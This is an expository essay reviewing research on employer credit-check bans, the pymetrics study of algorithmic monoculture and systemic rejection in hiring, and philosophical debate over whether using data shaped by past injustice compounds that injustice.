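Other job-seekers saw no clear change, but Friedberg and colleagues could not rule out a small loss for them. They estimate that the ban raises employment among distressed people, who make up 18% of the labour force, by about 2 percentage points. A fall of less than half a point among the other 82% would be enough to leave total employment unchanged.

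Neighbourhood data suggest that something like this happened. *No more credit score* (Ballance, Clifford and Shoag, 2020) found that bans shifted employment towards people in the areas with the lowest average credit scores. In a draft of the paper, the researchers estimate that employment rose by 3.7 to 7.5%, relative to other areas, where the average score was under 620, the usual line for subprime lending. Employment fell in areas just above that line, with the largest losses at average scores between 630 and 650. Employers generally see a credit report rather than a score, but the results were similar when the researchers ranked areas by overdue accounts.

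Another check used commuting patterns. For example, two neighbourhoods in Massachusetts, which had no ban, might both send commuters to Connecticut, which had one. If the ban mattered, more residents of the neighbourhood with worse credit should start commuting to Connecticut. Commuting across the country followed this pattern. A local boom can't easily explain it, because the comparison already accounts for changes in each neighbourhood's total employment.

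The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. An earlier version of the paper, *No More Credit Score* (Clifford and Shoag, 2016), put it at 1.9 to 3.3%. Because these figures are neighbourhood averages, they don't prove that the people who got the jobs had bad credit.

### Fewer vacancies, and losses for Black job-seekers

A ban might also make employers less willing to hire. In *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets*, Cortés, Glover and Tasci (2022) compared job advertisements in occupations covered by the bans with those in exempt occupations. After a ban, advertisements in covered occupations fell by 5.5% relative to those in exempt ones. They argue that the comparison is fair because states chose the exemptions to prevent theft and fraud, not because of how many jobs were available, and because the two groups had followed similar trends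 before the bans.

The 5.5% figure compares covered occupations with exempt ones, so it may overstate how many vacancies disappeared. If advertisements fell by 3% in covered occupations and rose by 2.5% in exempt ones, the gap would still be about 5.5%, but much of it would come from hiring that had moved to exempt occupations. The fall could also be temporary. In Corbae and Glover's model, firms post 4.1% fewer vacancies at first, but the average job-finding rate eventually rises slightly above its level before the ban.

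Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, estimate that the bans lowered the job-finding rate of Black job-seekers by 3 percentage points. For scale, about 17% of all unemployed Americans left unemployment each month in 2009. Black workers who found a job after a ban were also 4 percentage points more likely to lose it involuntarily.

Ballance and colleagues, using a different survey, also found that employment among Black people in the labour force fell by about 1 percentage point relative to other groups in the same state. The fall was about half as large for people under 22, though that result disappeared when the researchers allowed for existing trends in each state.

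### Why losing a signal can hurt the group with worse credit

In economics, a signal is any information that an employer uses to judge an applicant's ability. An employer who loses one signal will rely more on the others, which is known as signal substitution. Bartik and Nelson argue that a group's average credit matters less than how precise the banned signal was for its members, and that a ban harms the group if that signal was more precise for them than whatever replaces it.

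Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and 50 in each group could do it well. The employer wants to hire only people who have at least a 70% chance of doing the job well. Interviews are less reliable for group B, perhaps because the interviewers come from group A and misread group B's applicants more often. Group B also has worse credit.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
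| Applicants with a clean credit report | 60 | 40 |
| Pass the interview (able / not able) | 40 / 10 | 30 / 20 |
| Pass and have a clean report (able / not able) | 32 / 4 | 18 / 4 |
| Hired when the employer sees reports | 36 | 22 |
| Hired after a ban, if everyone who passes gets a job | 50 | 50 |
| Hired after a ban, if the employer judges each group separately | 50 | 0 |

With credit reports, the employer hires people who pass the interview and have a clean report, since 89% of such people in group A and 82% in group B are able. No other combination of interview and report results reaches 70%. Group B does worse, as the critics said.

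The effect of a ban depends on how the employer responds. If he hires everyone who passes the interview, the gap closes, as supporters of the bans hoped. But only 60% of the group B applicants who pass are able, compared with 80% in group A. If he knows this and keeps his 70% standard, he will hire nobody from group B. That includes the 18 able people who passed the interview and had clean reports, because he can no longer see the reports that set them apart.

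The last row is a case of statistical discrimination, so the harm comes from the ban and the employer's prejudgement together.

Bartik and Nelson estimate that interviews and other remaining signals are noisier for Black job-seekers than for white ones, with a standard deviation of error about 60% higher. They inferred this from who found and kept jobs, using a statistical model, which is less direct than testing actual interviews. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found a similar problem in credit scores, which predict loan defaults less precisely for historically under-served groups, mainly because their credit files contain less information. A credit report can be a poor signal for Black applicants and still be a better one than an interview.

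Employers also raised their education and experience requirements. Ballance and colleagues examined about 74 million online job advertisements and found that, in cities with low average credit scores, the share asking for a college degree rose by about 5 percentage points after a ban, and the average experience required rose by about three months. This could hurt Black applicants even if employers never consider race. Neighbourhoods with more Black residents tend to have fewer college graduates relative to the number of people with fair credit scores, so a degree requirement excludes more of their residents than the credit check did.

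### When only a bankruptcy disappears

US credit bureaus delete a bankruptcy from a person's report after seven or ten years, depending on its type. In *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020) used these deletions to study what happens when one person's record improves while the rules for everyone else stay the same. They linked bankruptcy records to tax records and compared people whose bankruptcy had just come off the report with people whose bankruptcy still appeared.

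Credit scores rose, and people borrowed more on credit cards and mortgages. Their employment and earnings did not change, and the earnings estimate was precise, with a margin of error of only about 2% either way. Dobbie and colleagues conclude that credit reports matter a great deal to lenders, who have little other information, but much less to employers, who have many other ways to judge an applicant.

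The bans may still have had an effect. Employers care more about debts in collection than about old bankruptcies, and most people who have been bankrupt still have a poor report after the entry disappears. A ban hides the whole report, including recent missed payments. Evidence from Sweden also points to larger effects for more recent entries. Friedberg and colleagues cite a study of Swedish pawnshop borrowers by Bos, Breza and Liberman, in which deleting records of default after three years raised employment substantially.

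### Which findings conflict

The gains for distressed job-seekers and the losses for Black job-seekers can both be real, because the two groups only partly overlap. Suppose 30 of every 100 Black job-seekers are financially distressed and the other 70 have good credit. If a ban raises the monthly chance of finding work by 4 percentage points for the 30 and lowers it by 6 points for the 70, the average for Black job-seekers falls by 3 points.

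Friedberg and colleagues could not test this, because their survey included few Black job-seekers in states with a ban and their estimates changed when they left out particular states. They do not dispute the results on race. The studies also generally found that the bans had little or no effect on total employment, so the bans mostly changed who got the jobs.

The evidence on how well new hires suited their jobs is harder to reconcile. Black workers hired after a ban lost their jobs more often, which suggests that employers had given up useful information. But distressed workers hired after a ban stayed in their jobs longer, which suggests that the reports had led employers to pass over good matches. Again, these are different groups of people, but it is not obvious why removing the same report would make hiring worse for one and better for the other.

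Studies also conflict on the effect of the bans themselves. In a side test, Dobbie and colleagues looked at people in the first four states with a ban who had gone bankrupt a few years earlier, and found no significant effect on employment. Friedberg and colleagues repeated the test and got the same result. They suggest that yearly tax records are too coarse to show people finding work a few weeks sooner, and that people who have gone bankrupt differ from people who have just missed a bill. Both explanations are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for either.

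The 28% estimate also looks large given that the number of credit checks fell by about a tenth. Checks may have fallen most for the jobs that distressed people apply for, and the Equifax figures are poor. Even so, the evidence that distressed job-seekers gained is stronger than the evidence that they gained this much. Two teams using different data found that Black workers lost, though they studied many of the same laws over the same years, when unemployment was unusually high.

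### Criminal records and insurance

"Ban the box" laws forbid employers to ask about criminal records on the first application form, where applicants with a record would otherwise tick a box. These laws seem to have worked out worse than the credit bans, which apparently helped financially distressed job-seekers. In the research that Friedberg and colleagues summarise, Agan and Starr found that Black applicants got fewer callbacks under these laws, and Doleac and Hansen found lower employment among Black workers. Two other studies found no gain in employment for people with criminal records, whom the laws were meant to help.

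Timing may explain the difference. A credit ban stops most employers from ever seeing the report, but under a ban-the-box law they can still check for a criminal record later. Before that check, an employer who wants to avoid people with records may guess from race, and so turn away Black applicants who have no record.

If such guessing is common, giving employers more information should help the people they would otherwise suspect. Some evidence supports this. Ballance and colleagues cite research by Holzer, Raphael and Stoll in which employers who checked criminal records were more likely to hire Black workers. Friedberg and colleagues cite a study by Wozniak in which drug testing raised employment among low-skilled Black men. But Finlay found that people who had no criminal record but belonged to groups with high rates of imprisonment did no better when more employers ran checks.

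Hiding information can also work well. Ballance and colleagues mention research by Goldin and Rouse, who found that orchestras hired more women when musicians auditioned behind a screen. The screen hides the player's sex but lets the judges hear the playing, which is the best evidence they have. A credit ban does nearly the reverse, since it removes evidence but leaves the applicant's race visible in the interview.

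US insurers also use credit reports, from which they calculate a credit-based insurance score to predict claims, not loan defaults. A ban would work differently in insurance because an insurer mostly sets a price, whereas an employer either hires someone or doesn't. Suppose a car insurer charges $800 to drivers with good credit and $1,200 to those with bad credit, and that 30 of 100 drivers in group A and 70 of 100 in group B have bad credit. The average premium is $920 in group A and $1,080 in group B. If a ban leads the insurer to charge everyone $1,000, the $160 gap disappears.

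But the insurer will probably look for a substitute. Suppose it charges $1,150 in some postcodes and $850 in others, and 40 of the 100 members of group A and 60 of the 100 in group B live in the expensive ones. The average price becomes $970 for group A and $1,030 for group B, so more than a third of the gap returns. If the insurer uses braking sensors instead, the gap will depend on whether the groups drive differently.

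## One vendor's scores used by many employers

Employers who read the same credit report can still judge it differently. If they all buy scores from the same vendor, they share the judgement as well as the data. Whether that is unfair depends on what happens to people across many applications, because a set of decisions can be unfair even if each one is fair.

### Fair decisions with an unfair result

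Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, start from a definition called individual fairness, under which a decision-maker must treat similar people similarly. It requires a measure, D(u, v), of how much two people differ for the task at hand, from 0 (not at all) to 1. If p(u) and p(v) are the chances that the decision-maker accepts each of them, the decisions are individually fair when every pair of people satisfies

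- |p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

Two equally qualified people must therefore have the same chance. The definition doesn't specify how to measure qualifications, and Dwork and Ilvento assume that a suitable measure exists.

In one example, two students have qualifications of 0.5 and 0.01, so their chances may differ by at most 0.49. Two colleges each admit the first student with a probability of 0.5 and the second with a probability of 0.01, so each college is fair on its own. But a student mainly cares about getting at least one place. The first student's chance is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, and the second's is 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. The gap is 0.73, well over the limit of 0.49.

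That result may not seem very unjust, since the stronger student was ahead anyway. In another of their examples, a recruiter and a seller of household goods compete to show an advertisement to each visitor to a website. Suppose the recruiter bids for each of two equally qualified women with a probability of 50%. The seller bids for the first, a new mother, with a probability of 60% and for the second with a probability of 10%, and outbids the recruiter whenever both bid. The mother then has a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance of seeing the job advertisement, and the other woman has a 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% chance. Both advertisers may have been fair by their own measures, because the women are equally qualified for the job but differ as shoppers.

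If the recruiter responds by bidding more for women in general, it will mostly reach women the seller ignores. The average for women may then look right even though mothers still miss the job advertisement. Dwork and Ilvento propose choosing at random which advertiser may bid. With even odds, both women would see the job advertisement 25% of the time, but more advertising slots would stay empty.

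Hiring can also be fair overall when each firm's decisions are unfair. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally qualified and apply to the same two firms. The first firm has an 80% chance of accepting Ann and a 20% chance of accepting Ben, and the second firm has the reverse. Both firms are unfair, but Ann and Ben each have a 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 84% chance of getting at least one offer.

This depends on the firms having opposite biases. If the second firm adopts the first firm's rule but decides separately, Ann's chance of an offer is 96% and Ben's is 36%. If both firms act on a single decision, Ann's chance is 80% and Ben's is 20%, so applying to the second firm doesn't improve Ben's chance.

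### One set of games, many jobs

Kathleen Creel is a philosopher who studies algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. She told the Financial Times that a dominant vendor's quirks can appear across a whole sector, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which Creel co-wrote, uses the records of one such vendor, pymetrics. It analyses 4,197,168 applications, all scored by pymetrics, that 3,372,132 people made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The employers included banks, manufacturers and warehouse operators.

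1. The applicant plays 12 or 16 short online games, which measure traits such as planning, trust and willingness to take risks. Twelve of the games are the same for every job.
2. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to tell at least 50 of the firm's current employees in a role from random people in its database.
3. The model gives the applicant a score between 0 and 1. In the study's data, pymetrics recommends people who score above 0.5, which is 58.2% of applications on average.
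4. pymetrics stores the game results and uses them again if the person applies for another job on its platform within 330 days.

If someone does badly on the vendor's games one afternoon, the scores can count against them when they apply to a different employer ten months later. The first application is the source context and the later one is the target decision.

The training method could also pass on earlier discrimination, because the label records whom each employer hired and kept. Sarah Bana, another of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that those workforces probably aren't very diverse. She guesses that behaviour in the games also acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone close to poverty may approach risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. She stressed that the study has no causal evidence.

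### How an average can hide adverse impact

Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people, 53.3% from Asian people, 56.8% from Hispanic people and 58.3% from white people. The four-fifths ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold. In an earlier published pooled analysis, the company's researchers also found no cause for concern.

But an employer fills particular positions, and a pooled figure can hide large gaps in some of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. These invented figures show the effect:

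| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70 of 100 | 58 of 100 | 0.83 |
| Finance job | 35 of 100 | 58 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 105 of 200 | 116 of 200 | 0.91 |

Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

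| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most-recommended group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Tests of hundreds of positions will show some large gaps by chance, so these figures include a statistical correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Without it, 17.6% of positions would show adverse impact on Black applicants. The share of applications affected is larger than the share of positions affected, partly because a gap is more likely to be statistically significant at a position with many applicants.

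Grouping jobs by occupation hid most of the adverse impact. The average ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. Adverse impact by sex alone was rare, and 0.56% of women's applications went to positions that disadvantaged women.

pymetrics had tried to prevent such gaps. In a study that the company funded, outside researchers checked seven of its models and found that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Gaps could still arise through distribution shift, if real applicants differed from the people in the test data. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics had developed the models, so they could not tell whether this happened.

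About 62% of applicants did not identify with any of the four racial groups in the study, mostly because they gave no answer. The researchers expect that this makes their totals too low, since it leaves out affected applicants and excludes some positions altogether. The percentages could be too high or too low if people who state their race score differently from those who don't. Many applicants also lived outside the United States, and the most common city was London, so a gap that fails the American test may be in a job that American law doesn't cover.

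The study is strong evidence that pymetrics's recommendations had adverse impact. It did not measure who would have done the jobs well, so it does not show how much of the gap was between equally qualified people.

### Rejected by every employer

Bommasani and colleagues use the term systemic rejection for when someone is not recommended for any position they apply to. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten.

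Some people would be unlucky every time even if the positions had nothing in common. If k positions reject applicants at rates r₁, r₂, … rₖ and decide independently, the chance of being rejected by all of them is

- r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

pymetrics declined to recommend 41.8% of applications on average. If every position had that rejection rate, the chance of ten rejections would be 0.418¹⁰, or about 0.02%. The observed 4% is more than 200 times as high.

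That comparison exaggerates the excess, because some positions are much stricter than others and some people apply mainly to the strict ones. If half of applicants each apply to ten positions that reject 60% of applicants, and the other half to ten that reject 24%, the average rejection rate is still 42%. But 0.6% of the first half and almost none of the second would be rejected everywhere, which is 0.3% of all applicants. The researchers' baseline accounts for this by multiplying the actual rejection rates of the positions each person chose, then averaging over people. Systemic rejection was significantly above this baseline for every number of applications.

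The figure for four applications is more reliable than the figure for ten, because 35,712 people applied to four positions and only 522 applied to exactly ten. The 4% for ten applications is about 21 people. Most applicants (84%) applied to one position.

A few of the repeated rejections were automatic. The researchers found 42 models that each served positions at more than one company, so anyone who applied to two positions served by the same model with the same game results would get the same score twice. Very few people did this. More often, the repeated rejections came from different models that gave similar weight to the same stored results.

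An excess over the baseline doesn't by itself show that the shared vendor caused it, because independent employers can agree about who is a weak candidate. Suppose each employer runs its own test. Half of applicants are strong and fail each test 20% of the time, and the other half are weak and fail 64% of the time. The average failure rate is 42%, so the baseline for failing all four of four applications is about 3% (0.42⁴). But 8.5% of applicants will fail all four (the average of 0.2⁴ for the strong half and 0.64⁴ for the weak half), even though the employers share nothing.

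Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the correspondence study by Kline, Rose and Walters, which sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US employers. They treated résumés with the same name and personal traits as one applicant. Rejection by every employer was about as common as the baseline predicts. Among applicants with four applications, for example, 28.9% were rejected every time, compared with a predicted 33.3%. The researchers conclude that such rejections may exceed the baseline only when a single vendor does the screening.

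This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed the résumés to be equally appealing, which left few weak candidates for the employers to agree about. Real applicants differ more in how appealing they are, so their rejections would probably be correlated even if people read every application. Reusing game results must account for some of the excess at pymetrics, since any luck in the games carries over to later applications, but the study can't separate that effect from real differences in ability.

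Employers could find out by letting a random sample of applicants through the first stage and seeing how they do, as Bana recommends in her interview with Smith.

### Would more applications help?

An algorithm gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could test what would have happened if people had applied more widely. pymetrics ran 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants and got usable results for 939 of them. The applicant with the fewest recommendations got 52, so no one was rejected by every model.

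Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers drew random positions for each person from a narrower set, made up of models that had also assessed people who applied to the same jobs. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

A recommendation only means that a recruiter sees the application, and the study did not follow people to a final hiring decision. Some clients sorted candidates into several tiers instead of two. Because positions received 2,404 applications on average, too many for staff to read, the researchers assume that "not recommended" means rejected. That assumption is reasonable for most of these jobs.

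The data also end in 2022, before employers began using language models as screeners, and cover only one vendor, which uses an unusual kind of test. Lichtenberg reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

### The case that variety would not help

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that monoculture is less harmful than its critics think. Its main point is that employers have a roughly fixed number of jobs to fill. If a firm turns one candidate down, it hires another, who is then no longer competing for the next job. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be out of work whether the firms share one ranking or use 90 different ones.

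Even when employers rank candidates differently, the same person can be rejected by all of them year after year. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each hires its first choice, and B gets no job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they will hire C and A, and B will again get no job.

Hedden and Raghavan apply similar reasoning to groups. Using 90 different rankings can shut out a group of ten people even if none of the rankings puts its members last, because a candidate whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm has a different first choice. Whether it is riskier for firms to share one algorithm or use different ones depends on the algorithms available. If every algorithm puts some group at the bottom, sharing one is certain to exclude a group, while using different ones might not. If no algorithm does, sharing one cannot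 exclude a whole group, but using different ones still could.

They model a market in which algorithms rank all the candidates and make the hiring decisions. They acknowledge that real firms advertise at different times and that people don't apply everywhere. Within those limits, their argument about numbers is convincing. The pymetrics results do not show that shared scores increase unemployment.

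The argument is much weaker against concerns about who gets the jobs. A shared score is more likely to shift jobs from one group to another than to exclude a group entirely. For example, 100 equally able people from each of two groups might compete for 100 jobs, and the score might give 60 jobs to one group and 40 to the other. The same number of people are hired as under a fair system, but ten fewer members of the second group get jobs.

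Using several vendors would reduce this gap only if their biases ran in different directions, as with Ann and Ben. If all the vendors train their models on similar workforces, using several may change little. Hedden and Raghavan expect algorithms to make correlated errors because developers often use overlapping data. The pymetrics study covers only one vendor, so it cannot show whether different vendors share biases. It does show that one vendor's models can differ a great deal, since it found no adverse impact for most positions.

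### The objections that survive

Reusing old results is a problem even if the number of jobs is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared score prevents people from improving their prospects only in a caricature of monoculture, in which the algorithm uses nothing a person can change. For up to 330 days, pymetrics came close to that caricature, because an applicant's game results stayed the same even if they gained a qualification or practised for interviews.

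Hedden and Raghavan find two objections about information more convincing. One is that different algorithms make different mistakes, so a good candidate whom one firm overlooks may impress another. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that used separate, equally accurate algorithms hired better people on average than firms that shared one.

A shared algorithm may also learn too little. If it underrates someone and nobody hires her, there will be no record of her work from which to correct the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, and firms that started with different information made better hires and had a better idea of who the best candidates were. This matters for protected groups because algorithms often have less data on minority candidates. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study by Li and colleagues, which used a large company's hiring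 data to test an algorithm that gives extra credit to candidates whose estimates are uncertain. It selected a more diverse set of people than algorithms that picked the highest estimates.

### What variety would cost

A single algorithm that pooled the information from all the separate ones performed best in both sets of simulations. It would keep most of the benefits of variety, but someone would first have to build the separate algorithms or collect the data behind them. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is always practical.

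Separate algorithms also have drawbacks for applicants. Someone who applies to ten employers with ten different tests has to take all ten, whereas pymetrics applicants can often play the games just once. People with more time and money can make more applications, and Hedden and Raghavan point out that extra applications help more when the algorithms differ. Auditors would also have more work, since Bommasani and colleagues could examine 156 employers because one company held all the records.

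*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) argues that different algorithms are worth having only if they open opportunities to different people. Vendors with different names or methods are therefore not enough. The paper adds that a single algorithm could open opportunities to different people by including some randomness.

Choosing applicants at random loses an employer few successful hires if it does so only near the cut-off. Suppose 100 applicants just above the cut-off would succeed in the job 52% of the time, and 100 just below it would succeed 48% of the time. If the employer picks 100 of these 200 at random, it can expect 50 successes instead of 52. If the two groups' success rates were 80% and 20%, it would expect 50 instead of 80. A lottery near the cut-off also gives people with borderline scores a new chance at each employer, but it doesn't help someone whose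 stored score is far too low.

A second attempt at the games would help that person more. If one able applicant in ten fails because of a bad day, and every employer uses the stored result, those applicants will fail everywhere. One independent retake would reduce their share from 10% to 1% without any employer changing vendor. However, some people would raise their scores by practising the games rather than by getting better at the job, and those with the most time to practise would gain the most.

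## Is it wrong to use evidence shaped by an earlier injustice?

The warehouse employer turned away applicants who had defaulted on loans, including some who had defaulted only because lenders overcharged them. He hadn't overcharged anyone himself, the reports were accurate, and he applied the same rule to everyone. Philosophers disagree about whether he still wronged those applicants and, if so, why.

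The best-known argument that he did comes from the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*. Compounding injustice means making someone worse off because of the effects of a wrong they have already suffered. Her argument has four steps:

1. Someone suffered a wrong.
2. The wrong left a trace in the data, such as a low income or a weak education.
3. A decision-maker treats the wrong or its trace as a reason to decide against that person, which leaves her worse off.
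4. There is a moral reason not to add to an injustice in this way, even for people who had no part in the original wrong.

Her main example is Amy, whose partner abused her. Abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that prices by risk will charge Amy more. The insurer did not abuse Amy, but it uses the abuse to set her premium and so adds a financial loss to her injuries.

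Correcting the data would not help Amy, because they are already accurate. Hellman thinks critics of biased data have mostly overlooked data that accurately record the effects of injustice. Switching to other features may not help either. In another of her examples, Darnell earns less than he should because employers discriminated against him. A lender knows that judging people by income hurts Black applicants, so it uses a model to find other predictors, which turn out to be credit history, health and marital status. But low pay can lead to missed payments and make marriage less likely, and the stress of discrimination can damage health, so the new features may reflect the same injustice.

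Hellman recommends having the model search for features that predict repayment and also reduce the disparity. If this greatly lowers accuracy, she takes that as a sign that the predictions risked compounding injustice. But accuracy could also fall because the model has lost information unrelated to any injustice.

### How much the reason weighs

Hellman gives significant weight to the reason against adding to an earlier injustice, but accepts that other reasons can outweigh it. Suppose someone has a violent partner who was himself a victim of abuse. Leaving him adds to the harm he has suffered, but the danger of staying matters more. His history may still be a reason to give him time to get help.

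She thinks that in hiring, the reason may matter only for borderline candidates. Her example is Aliyah, who lacks skills that employers want because the state unjustly underfunded her school. If the cut-off on a skills test is 70, an employer might have good reason to hire Aliyah with a score of 68 but not 40. The decision also depends on the job, because a weak pilot can do more harm than a weak receptionist.

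Hellman thinks the reason is strong enough in Amy's case that insurers should not charge her more. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, 50 of them abuse victims, and each has a policy that pays $100,000. Each year 3 in 1,000 victims die, compared with 1 in 1,000 other customers. Ignoring overheads, prices based on risk would be $300 a year for victims and $100 for everyone else. A single price of $110 would cover the same claims.

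One insurer may not be able to do this alone. If a rival offers $100 to customers who are not victims, those customers will leave, and the first insurer will be left with 50 customers who each pay $110 and cost it $300. Hellman therefore thinks a law binding all insurers may be necessary. She cites a 2015 count that found 42 US states prohibited at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

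The reason is also weaker when the decision-maker is less sure that an injustice caused the trait. Suppose 40 of every 100 defaulters in group B would have repaid at a fair interest rate, but only 5 of every 100 in group A. The warehouse employer cannot tell which defaulters these are. If he overlooks defaults only in group B, he discriminates directly against group A. If he overlooks all defaults, he avoids this discrimination but gives up what he could have learned from the reports about the other applicants.

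It is also unclear whether the original harm has to be a wrong. Hellman imagines Brett, who grew up with a father and brother who went to prison. Crime in the family predicts reoffending, and a parole board must decide whether to count his family's crimes against him. Many people would object to that, even if nobody had wronged Brett. Hellman limits her argument to injustice because she is more confident about that case, but she doesn't rule out a similar reason to avoid compounding misfortune.

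### A decision-maker who had no part in the wrong

The third step is the most disputed. Hellman thinks that someone who adds to a victim's losses compounds the injustice only if she acts because of the injustice or its effects. A shopkeeper who opens near a competitor struggling after a robbery makes the competitor worse off, but she compounds the wrong only if she opens there because of the robbery or the trouble it caused.

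In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021), the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson changes the example. A chain opens shops wherever local demand is unmet, including where the robbery left it unmet, so the chain is acting on an effect of the robbery. Eidelson thinks the chain could choose not to open a shop there as an act of charity, but that it doesn't owe this to the robbed shopkeeper, and that other people probably need the charity more.

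Eidelson makes the same point about early release from prison. Suppose childhood abuse makes people more likely to commit violent crimes. A state that counts a history of abuse against prisoners uses the wrong itself as evidence. If the state instead tests for a violent personality, which abuse may have caused, it would have the same use for the test in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks that in this second case the state owes an abused prisoner only what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous.

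Hellman's definition covers both versions because in each one the state acts on the abuse or its effects. She argues that an employer who rejects Aliyah for weak skills bears some responsibility because it chose its criteria knowing that some people lack skills through injustice. Eidelson reports that she still held this view in her reply to him and suggested that their intuitions may simply differ.

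Eidelson thinks two other concerns explain why Amy's case is persuasive. First, people should avoid making things worse for those who are already badly off through no fault of their own. Second, an insurer who treats abuse as just another pricing variable seems to accept the abuse. To show that this second concern doesn't depend on an earlier harm to the same person, he imagines a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice. An employer rejects her because of a generalisation about Black candidates that is true only because of injustice to others. The rejection still seems objectionable.

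In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen also proposes a simpler explanation, a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off, perhaps together with a duty not to involve ourselves in injustice. Suppose two applicants are equally poor because past employers cheated them of wages. Both fail a typing test, one because her school was unjustly underfunded and the other because she never bothered to practise. Only the first rejection compounds an injustice on Hellman's account, whereas on Lippert-Rasmussen's the employer has the same reason to avoid harming either applicant.

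If Amy were rich and happy, it would still seem wrong to charge her more because a former partner beat her, so hardship cannot be the whole explanation. The objection seems weaker if the insurer never asks about abuse and charges her more for high blood pressure, which the abuse happened to cause. Hellman's argument is therefore most convincing when a decision-maker uses the earlier wrong itself as evidence, rather than one of its effects. Most data in hiring and lending, including the loan defaults in the warehouse example, are more like Amy's blood pressure.

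### When ignoring the data harms the same group

Refusing to use evidence shaped by an earlier injustice can hurt the people the refusal is meant to protect. Eidelson gives the example of a bank whose accurate predictions lead it to give few mortgages to Black applicants. If the bank relaxes its criteria, some of the new borrowers may default and lose their homes.

Suppose the bank makes 100 more loans. Each borrower who keeps their home gains $20,000, and each who defaults loses the home and ends up $60,000 worse off. The group gains $400,000 in total if 20 borrowers default, but loses $400,000 if 30 do.

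On Hellman's account, the bank doesn't compound an injustice when it refuses a loan that would have ruined the applicant, because the refusal doesn't make that person worse off. But the bank can't tell in advance who will default. If it uses the data, it compounds an injustice against applicants who would have repaid, and if it ignores the data, it harms those who will default by lending to them.

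Bans on credit checks in hiring suggest that the harm can also fall on other members of the group. An employer who ignores credit reports to avoid repeating unfair lending also ignores the clean reports of other applicants from the same group. The moral reason Hellman describes may be real, but it does not settle what the employer should do.

### Patterned inequality

Eidelson's own objection to accurate prediction concerns its future effects on patterned inequality, which is inequality in status, resources and opportunities that follows a socially important trait such as race or sex. He argues that such inequality does damage that equally large differences unrelated to such a trait would not.

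If employers notice that fewer members of a group have a skill, they may treat membership as a sign that someone lacks it. Members then have less reason to learn the skill, which makes the stereotype more accurate. Where neighbourhoods and social networks are segregated, one person's bad luck also affects the opportunities of others in the group. Stigma makes people outside the group less sympathetic to its members, and Eidelson contrasts the American response to crack in Black communities with the response to opioids in white ones.

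Choosing the best candidates tends to preserve the inequality left by an earlier injustice, because people who had fewer opportunities will on average perform worse. This holds even if an employer can predict everyone's performance perfectly. Real predictions tend to increase the inequality, because strong candidates from a disadvantaged group often look less like other strong candidates. Suppose 80 of the 100 best candidates come from group A and 20 from group B, but only 60 of those from group A and 10 of those from group B look promising on paper. If an employer hires those 70, group B's share falls from 20% to about 14%.

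If the same inequalities had come about innocently, Eidelson would see just as much reason to reduce them, so his argument can cover cases that Hellman's cannot. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the US Supreme Court ruled against a minimum height for prison guards that excluded many women. Women's shorter average height does not result from an injustice, so the rule does not compound one, but it does help to keep women out of a male-dominated occupation.

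Unlike Hellman's argument, Eidelson's gives an applicant whom an employer rejects no special complaint of her own, since the aim is to improve society's overall pattern. Eidelson accepts that his argument gives no reason to help someone equally badly off whose success would not change the pattern. It also depends on results, so if relaxed lending criteria set Black borrowers back overall, he would favour the stricter ones.

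### Bottlenecks to opportunity

A rejection also matters more when people have few other ways to succeed. Jain and colleagues develop this idea using the work of the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who uses the term "bottleneck" for a decision that people must get past to reach later opportunities. A bottleneck's severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects, and on whether it is an absolute bar or only a mild preference. Its legitimacy depends on how strong the justification for it is.

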